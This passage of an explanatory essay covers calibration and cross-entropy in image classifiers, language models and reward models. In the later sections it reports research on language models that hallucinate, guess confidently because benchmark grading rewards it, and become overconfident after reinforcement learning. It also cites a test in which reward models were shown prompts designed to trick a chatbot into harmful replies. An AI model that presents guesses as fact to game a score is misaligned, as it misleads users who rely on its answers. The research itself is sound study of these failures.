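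Later results suggest that networks without convolutions have no general advantage in calibration. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) fine-tuned four networks on each of four medical image datasets, and the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers.

Hekler and colleagues found that three newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet, meaning that they were right more often than their probabilities implied. This is the opposite of the 2017 problem. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

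The study lists architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence, but does not test them. Some kinds of regularisation would cause underconfidence even with unlimited data. For example, label smoothing of 0.1 with 1,000 classes trains the model to give a probability of 0.9001 to a class that is certain.

### A benchmark of corrections in 2026

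*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments, each on one model's outputs for one data set. It ranked the corrections by the Brier score instead of the ECE, because replacing any model's outputs with the overall class frequencies would bring the ECE close to zero but make the outputs useless.

A proper loss avoids this because it is the sum of the calibration error and the refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after a perfect adjustment of the outputs. An adjustment cannot separate two cases that have the same output, so it cannot reduce the refinement error. If the loss falls after an adjustment, the calibration error must therefore have fallen. An adjustment can still increase the refinement error, and any such increase raises the loss.

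The next table shows the average share of rival methods that the uncorrected model and the best correction beat.

| Models | Uncorrected model | Best correction |
|---|---|---|
| Classical models on tables, two classes | about 0.5 | about 0.6 |
| Recent models on tables, two classes | below 0.5 | above 0.7 |
| Image models, two classes | below 0.2 | above 0.8 |
| Image models, several classes | below 0.2 | about 0.95 |

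For classical models such as random forests and boosted trees, most corrections were about as likely to hurt as to help. Either the outputs were already close to calibrated or the held-out sets were too small to reveal the errors. Image models still benefited consistently, although the benchmark contains far fewer of them. These figures measure how often corrections helped, not by how much.

Corrections that sort outputs into bins did well on the ECE but often made the Brier score worse, because they give different cases the same output. With several classes, the best method on average was a form of matrix scaling with a penalty suited to the number of classes and cases. It has as many parameters as the version that failed in 2017, and ordinary matrix scaling still barely improved on temperature scaling, so the improvement came from the penalty. Berta and colleagues did not test language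 models.

### When a low loss implies calibration

A model can be calibrated even when it is far from the population minimiser. For example, a model that always predicts the overall class frequencies is calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that calibration depends on there being no simple adjustment of the outputs that would lower the loss much.

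For two classes and squared error, let η(f) be an adjustment that depends only on the output f, lies between −1 and 1 and never changes faster than f does. Two quantities follow from it:

- The smooth calibration error, s, is the largest value of E[(y − f) η(f)] over all such adjustments. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model.
- The post-processing gap, g, is the most by which the expected squared error can fall when f + η(f) replaces f, with outputs kept between 0 and 1.

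The theorem is that

s² ≤ g ≤ 2s

To prove the first inequality, take any η and let β = E[(y − f) η(f)]. Adding βη(f) to the output changes the expected squared error by −2β² + β²E[η(f)²]. Since η² is at most 1, the error falls by at least β². For the second inequality, adding η(f) lowers the error by 2E[(y − f) η(f)] − E[η(f)²], which is at most 2s.

If a model always states 0.8 and 70% of the cases are positive, its smooth calibration error is 0.1, and adjusting its probabilities can lower the squared error by at most 0.01. If no adjustment can lower the squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues proved a similar result for cross-entropy, with adjustments to the score instead of the probability.

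This explains why logistic regression can be badly calibrated even though it minimises a proper loss. In their example, the two classes are equally common, with the inputs of class 0 spread evenly from −3 to 1 and those of class 1 from −1 to 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives 0.67 at x = 0.5 and 0.90 at x = 1.5, where the true values are 0.5 and 1. A step-shaped curve would have a lower loss, but logistic regression can't produce one because its score is a straight-line function of x.

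A deep network can adjust its own outputs, for instance with an extra layer. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that large networks are often calibrated because training, or the people who design the network, would already have made any simple change that lowers the loss. They proved a version of this for an idealised procedure that minimises the expected squared error plus λ times a measure of complexity. If the available functions include all adjusted versions of each function, and an adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity, then s is at most √λ.

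The theorem concerns the loss on new data, but training lowers the loss on the training set. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain the 2017 results. Those networks fitted small data sets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their test loss. Later models had so much data that the two losses were nearly equal. Minderer and colleagues' finding that more pretraining data did not improve calibration fits this explanation poorly, although all the ResNets they compared were fine-tuned on the same ImageNet images.

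ConvNeXt is another difficulty because fitting a single number improved it greatly, which means that training had left a very simple adjustment unused. Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the theorem and real training is a conjecture, and their proofs cover only two classes. The condition also guarantees only calibration. The constant forecast of 0.21, for example, has a post-processing gap of zero because no adjustment can improve it.

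### Consistency without unique parameters

Statisticians call an estimate consistent if it converges to the truth as the data grow. Classical proofs assume a single best setting of the parameters, which neural networks do not have. Majumdar, Deo and colleagues proved consistency for two-class networks without that assumption in *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026). As the number of cases grows, the distance between the fitted parameters and the set of all parameters that give the true probabilities goes to zero. The parameters may keep moving within that set, but the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones.

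The argument is the one that econometricians used around 1970, which needs the average log-likelihood to be close to its expected value for all parameters at once. The proof assumes that

- the cases are independent and come from the same distribution
- the parameters stay within a closed, bounded region
- the network's output changes continuously with its parameters, and the log-likelihood stays below a limit with a finite average
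- some setting of the parameters gives exactly the true probabilities
- training finds a global maximum of the likelihood.

The second condition rules out the endless growth of weights on separable data. Majumdar and colleagues verified the third condition for standard fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. The last two conditions are much harder to justify. For training itself, the paper shows only that any limit point is stationary, and the proof assumes that every step lowers the loss, which training on small random batches does not guarantee.

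The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't establish how much data a given network needs to get close to the true probabilities. It shows that cross-entropy has the right target for networks, but it applies to a fixed network as the data grow without limit. A network trained on only 100 orders can still memorise them and output 0.99 for the late ones.

### Early stopping and regularisation

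In practice, developers usually stop training before the network has memorised its data, often when the validation loss is lowest. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025), from the same group as CalArena, shows that this can be the wrong moment. Suppose the two parts of the validation loss develop as follows:

| Epoch | Calibration error | Refinement error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
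| 10 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The total is lowest at epoch 10, when neither part is at its minimum. Training until epoch 20 and then correcting the outputs would give a loss of about 0.36. The group found this mismatch in various models. It recommends applying temperature scaling after every epoch and stopping when the corrected loss is lowest, which led to a lower test loss for several architectures and kinds of data. The method also resolves the conflict in Soudry and colleagues' advice, because a network can train for as long as its classifications improve if a correction afterwards undoes the growth in confidence.

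The same choice arises in setting the strength of regularisation. Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving with more weight decay even after accuracy began to fall. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) compared a penalty chosen for the lowest loss with one chosen for the fewest errors in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*. After temperature scaling, both gave very similar calibration, with an error of around 0.1% at a confidence of 0.75, but the penalty chosen for the fewest errors also brought individual outputs closer to those of the best possible classifier. Clarté and colleagues could check this because the best classifier is known in their theoretical setting, which is never the case with photographs.

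### Changed data

True class probabilities stay correct when the mix of inputs changes, but a calibrated model can lose its calibration. If kind A grows from 70% to 90% of orders, 27% of all orders are late, so the constant forecast of 0.21 is no longer calibrated. A model that gives 0.3 for A and 0 for B is still correct. A network that is calibrated only on average over its test set can therefore be miscalibrated on new data even if p(y|x) stays the same.

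Hekler and colleagues tested this with blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted versions of ImageNet. The older networks became more overconfident as the corruption got worse. The ECE of the newer ones fell, partly because two errors happened to offset each other. These networks were originally underconfident, and corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence.

Correcting the outputs on clean images removes that margin. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.8 and is right 90% of the time, and corruption lowers its accuracy to 80% without changing its confidence. The uncorrected network is then calibrated. If temperature scaling on clean images had raised its confidence to 0.9, it would be overconfident by 0.1. This happened to EVA, one of the newer networks. At the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling increased its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034.

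The newer networks lost this advantage on medical images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned them to recognise skin lesions, the networks' calibration error rose as the images became more corrupted, as it did for the older networks. The researchers conclude that the resilience on ImageNet came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs rather than from the architecture.

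## 2020 to 2026: what language models and reward models learn from cross-entropy

A language model is a classifier. Its input is a piece of text, and its classes are the tokens (words or parts of words from a large, fixed vocabulary) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the loss is the cross-entropy of each next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then adjust the resulting base model in post-training, often with reinforcement learning, which has a different target. One common form of post-training uses a reward model, a second network trained by maximum likelihood on comparisons made by people.

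### The distribution of continuations

Suppose many passages in the collection are about to name the capital of Australia, and 70% of them continue with "Sydney" and 30% with "Canberra". The expected cross-entropy is an entropy plus a KL divergence, as for any classifier, so it is lowest, at 0.611, when the model predicts 0.7 for Sydney and 0.3 for Canberra. A model that gave 0.99 to Canberra, the correct answer, would have a loss of 3.23, because the truth affects the loss only through what people write.

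The prediction can depend on all the preceding text, though. If encyclopedias nearly always name Canberra, the best prediction after the opening lines of an encyclopedia article gives Canberra a probability close to 1. Most long passages occur only once in the collection, so a model has to generalise from similar passages instead of counting how exact matches continue.

As with numbers written as digits, the probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities:

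p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂|w₁) × … × p(wₙ|w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Suppose an answer starts with "It" with probability 0.4 and "The" with probability 0.6. The only answer starting with "It" is "It is Canberra", and three answers starting with "The" are equally likely. The four answers then have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

Programs that generate text often use temperature scaling too, but they use it to make the output more or less varied. They raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to one.

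| Temperature | Sydney | Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Only a temperature of 1 reproduces the frequencies the model has learned. At a temperature close to zero, the program always picks the most probable token, which need not lead to the most probable text. In the example with four texts, it starts with "The" and ends with a text of probability 0.2, although "It is Canberra" has probability 0.4. At T = 0.5, "It is Canberra" appears 31% of the time, whereas squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the whole texts would give it 57%.

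### How often confident answers are right

For a multiple-choice question, the probability a model gives to the token A, B, C or D is a natural measure of its confidence. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared these probabilities with the share of correct answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the plots, which show that the base model was well calibrated and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) made a similar comparison on questions from US medical exams. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at the same probability.

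Open questions are harder to test because one answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 answers name Canberra, the confidence is 0.7. They ran more than 650 experiments with models from four families, on two sets of trivia questions and two of mathematics problems.

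Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. When base models wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was lower than its accuracy.

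To explain this, Nakkiran and colleagues extend the link that Błasiok and colleagues found between calibration and easy improvements in the loss. If answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its cross-entropy by making every wording of those answers less probable. Pretraining should find this improvement if it is easy to learn. But a language model has to make the change one token at a time, starting with the first, so it must be able to predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes anything. It can do this when the question asks for a capital city, but not when the answer depends on a long calculation.

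They tested this by training small add-ons to five base models. Each add-on had to predict immediately which final answers its model would give to a mathematics problem, and how often. Where these predictions were more accurate, the model was also better calibrated. The theory still depends on the unproved assumption that pretraining finds the easy improvements.

A calibrated model can still be confidently wrong about Australia, and it would look overconfident if tested only on questions about common misconceptions.

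The evidence on how post-training affects calibration is mixed. Many of the post-trained models in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments were overconfident. In their comparison of three versions of one model, the base version and a version trained to imitate example answers, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version given further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that DPO produced the worst calibration of four methods on two models, and that further fine-tuning improved it. But in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), post-trained Qwen3 models had a lower calibration error than their base versions at every size. Both results are consistent with the theory, which predicts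 calibration only for training with a proper loss and makes no prediction for other methods.

Users usually see neither token probabilities nor 50 samples, but they can ask a model how sure it is. The reply is generated like any other text, so maximum likelihood fits how often writers say "I'm 90% sure" in similar contexts, not how often those writers are right. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) examines stated confidence in tasks such as rating the emotional intensity of a text. On that task, GPT-5-mini scored 0.67 on one measure of miscalibration (lower is better). Fitting a logistic curve to 1,000 labelled examples reduced this to 0.04, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.37. Temperature scaling can lower a confidence of 0.8 towards 0.5 but never below it, so it cannot correct high confidence in answers that are mostly wrong.

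### Why reinforcement learning has a different target

Maximum likelihood averages over texts that people have written. Reinforcement learning averages over texts that the model itself generates, and maximises their expected reward. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, the first answer is right in 70% of such cases, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its expected reward is

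0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is a straight line that rises with q, so the best q is 1, as it was for absolute error on 0/1 labels. Giving the two answers with their true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, scores 0.58 on average, while always giving the first scores 0.7. All 50 samples from the second model give the same answer, so its measured confidence is 1, although it is right only 70% of the time.

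Developers often subtract a penalty, β × KL(q‖p₀), to keep the new model q close to the earlier model p₀. The objective then equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from q to the distribution

q*(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the expected reward of text y. The best model is therefore q*. If p₀ is 0.7 and 0.3 in the example, q* gives the first answer a probability of 0.78 with β = 1 and 0.99 with β = 0.1.

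The same formula reduces variety even when no answer is wrong. If two bedtime stories are equally probable under p₀ and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, a β of 0.02 makes the higher-reward story 148 times as probable as the other. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat both this loss of variety and confident errors as kinds of miscalibration, and argue that developers should routinely report and optimise calibration.

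The reward can also favour honest probabilities, for example if the model states a probability with its answer and the reward is minus the Brier score of that probability.

### From a good fit to false statements

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that a base model that fits its training text well will produce such falsehoods even if the text contains none. The revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in Nature in April 2026.

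The argument divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assumes that the training text comes only from V. It then turns the language model into a classifier that accepts a text as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Half of the classifier's test cases are valid texts, drawn as in training, and half are errors, drawn uniformly. The theorem is

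error rate of the language model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that the classifier accepts and the share of training text it accepts. It is a weak measure of miscalibration.

Suppose the only texts are claims about the birthdays of 100 people, all mentioned equally often. There are 100 true claims and 36,400 false ones. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 20. It gives each known birthday a probability of 0.01 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over all 365 dates for the other 20 people. Each claim it generates about those 20 people has a 364/365 chance of being false, so its overall error rate is 0.2 × 364/365 = 0.199.

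The classifier accepts the 80 known birthdays and rejects everything else. It wrongly rejects 20% of the valid half of its test, so its error rate is 0.1. It accepts a share of 0.8 in both the training text and the model's output, so δ = 0. With |V|/|E| = 0.003, the theorem gives a minimum of 0.197 for the model's error rate, just below the actual 0.199.

The proof handles the classifier's two kinds of error separately. Each false text that the classifier accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to its error rate, but the model generates that text with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If the classifier rejects some valid texts, a calibrated model must generate rejected texts about as often as they occur in training. Rejected valid texts can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, so the other rejected texts it generates are false.

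A model could avoid all errors by repeating only the 80 birthdays it has learned. Its δ would be 0.2, and its cross-entropy would be infinite because it would give zero probability to true claims about the other 20 people. A large δ also raises the loss in less extreme cases. If a program multiplies the probabilities of all accepted texts by a factor s and then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the expected cross-entropy at s = 1 has size δ. Unless δ is zero, some small change in s would therefore lower the loss.

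For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the theorem relates the error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, which developers can count. It draws on an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once estimates the probability that the next one will be new. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts a term for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The guaranteed error rate is therefore only about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

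The result fits the observation that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since these appear many times in the training text. It doesn't explain why models often invent book and article references even though most publications are mentioned repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may be because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Grading that rewards guessing

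Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess never scores worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 0.5 for L = 1 and 0.9 for L = 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question.

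To test the proposal, they gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

| Model | Share correct | With safeguard | Score, stated penalty of 1 | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
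| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers the share of correct answers, so a developer who cares about accuracy rankings would reject it, but it raises the score when graders subtract a point for each error. Much of this gain comes from applying the penalty rather than announcing it, because the safeguard also helped when the model wasn't told about the penalty. Models that were told adjusted how often they abstained, though not enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by never answering.

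### Is hallucination inevitable?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that a model can't avoid hallucinating just by giving up calibration. They use an earlier framework of Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which assumes that true statements are rare and that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. Almost all the probability that a model gives to unseen statements then goes to false ones, whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't solve the problem as long as the model goes beyond that data. The second assumption suits birthdays but not facts that follow a pattern, since a model that has learned to add can write correct sums it has never seen.

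Other researchers rely on a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match every computable ground truth on all inputs. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) calls this argument stronger than the statistical one. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) concludes from it that hallucination results from the architecture and needs a structural remedy.

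Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' proof, which rules out a model that is right about everything but not one that abstains whenever it might be wrong. A model that abstained in this way would no longer be the one with the lowest cross-entropy.

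### Why a low loss does not guarantee success after post-training

Several studies have found that the base model with the lowest cross-entropy is often not the best starting point for post-training. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains this for best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N answers and a checker keeps the best one. Success with this method is a good indication of how well reinforcement learning will work.

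Best-of-N sampling needs the model to give good answers enough probability to appear among N attempts. Let p(y|x) be the probability of answer y in the training distribution and q(y|x) the model's probability for it. The coverage profile is the share of answers, drawn from p, for which

p(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N

A low value is good. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can be low even when a few cases are very bad.

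In a made-up example, every problem has one correct answer, which is the only answer in the training distribution. Model A gives that answer a probability of 1/20 on every problem. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on 90% of problems and one in a billion on the rest.

| Model | KL divergence | Success with 1 attempt | Success with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 5% | 99.4% |
| B | 2.07 | 90% | 90% |

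Model B has the lower cross-entropy and is much better with a single attempt. With 100 attempts, Model A solves nearly every problem, while B still fails on one in ten.

The KL divergence bounds the coverage profile for N attempts, which is at most KL/log(N/e), but this bound is useless for long texts. If a model has a divergence of 0.01 per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 10. The bound then guarantees a coverage profile of at most 0.1 only with at least e¹⁰¹ attempts, a number with 44 digits.

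Maximum likelihood does better than this in practice, and Chen and colleagues prove why. Each time the model gives a training answer a probability N times too low, it loses log N in log-likelihood relative to the true distribution. A model that does this often cannot have the highest likelihood. Their bound on the coverage profile therefore shrinks as the number of training examples grows, and it does not depend directly on the length of the text. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters gives the true distribution exactly.

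The two measures can differ widely when events are rare. An event with a probability of 0.001 has a 61% chance of being absent from 500 training cases. If it is absent, maximum likelihood gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the model leaves only 0.1% of outcomes uncovered.

In experiments on a small graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted success better than the KL divergence when N was large. Coverage depends on the unknown true distribution, so developers can't measure it directly. Chen and colleagues propose choosing between saved versions of a model with a tournament that compares their likelihoods. In the graph task, this method found better models for repeated attempts than choosing the version with the lowest KL divergence. It is less certain that the same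 holds for large language models after reinforcement learning, because the theorem on success covers only best-of-N sampling.

### Reward models and the likelihood of a choice

For many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, no program can check whether an answer is good. Developers ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a reward model to give each response a score u. The usual noise model, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, assumes that the probability of choosing A over B is

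e^(u(A)) / (e^(u(A)) + e^(u(B)))

which is the sigmoid of u(A) − u(B). The loss is the Bernoulli NLL of the choice. For a single pair, the best difference in scores is the log odds of the choice.

Suppose that 60% of raters slightly prefer A, with a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B, and 40% strongly prefer B, with a utility of 10 for B and 0 for A. The mean utility is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. The reward model is trained only on the raters' choices, 60% of which are for A, so it scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Reinforcement learning then favours A. The choices would be the same if B's supporters gave it a utility of 1.1 instead of 10.

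*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college applications. Most of its users are wealthy and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a low score, although it matters far more to the few who need it.

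### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two responses, the reward model ranks them by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, with all pairs equally common. It follows from the gradient of cross-entropy, which is the prediction minus the label. At the minimum (ignoring a small penalty on large scores), the predicted number of wins for each response equals its actual number. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by wins.

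This can reverse a majority decision, for example when 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against the first rival | Wins against the second rival | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B | 60% against C | 0.6 |
| B | 40% against A | 100% against C | 0.7 |
| C | 40% against A | 0% against B | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to each rival, but the reward model ranks B first. The fitted scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. The noise model cannot represent these choices, so maximum likelihood finds the closest distribution that the model can represent. Without C, A would rank first, so the ranking depends on which other responses are in the data.

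Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely rank B last, B's Borda count falls to 0.4, and A ranks first.

The reward model does rank responses by mean utility if the variation between raters is independent and follows the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

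### Remedies for hidden context

Their own method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of one score. One version predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² and uses the loss

−log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B))/√(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

when a rater chooses A over B, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. A second version predicts the probabilities of several fixed utility values. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context affects how raters judge the response.

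They tested both on comparisons from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which was which. In the mean-and-variance version, the response explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness comparisons, 77% for the harmlessness comparisons and 53% for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the method had detected the conflict between the two aims.

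They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about helpfulness on harmless prompts. The cautious versions score each response by the lowest 1% of its utility distribution.

| Reward model | Training comparisons | Prefers harmful reply | Agrees on helpfulness |
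|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when combined with the cautious score. Without it, both versions scored the harmful reply higher more often than the ordinary model did. The cautious score suits safety, where one serious objection should count heavily. It would not help the low-income students, because the grant information divides raters.

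If developers record the context, such as which aim a rater was judging, they can train a separate reward model for each context and decide openly how to combine the models. They could also ask raters for numerical ratings and train with squared error, so that the model learns the mean utility, which is 0.6 for A and 4 for B in the first example. This gives people with extreme preferences more influence, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous, and it gives raters a reason to exaggerate. If the 40% who prefer B rated it 100 instead of 10, its mean would rise from 4 to 40.
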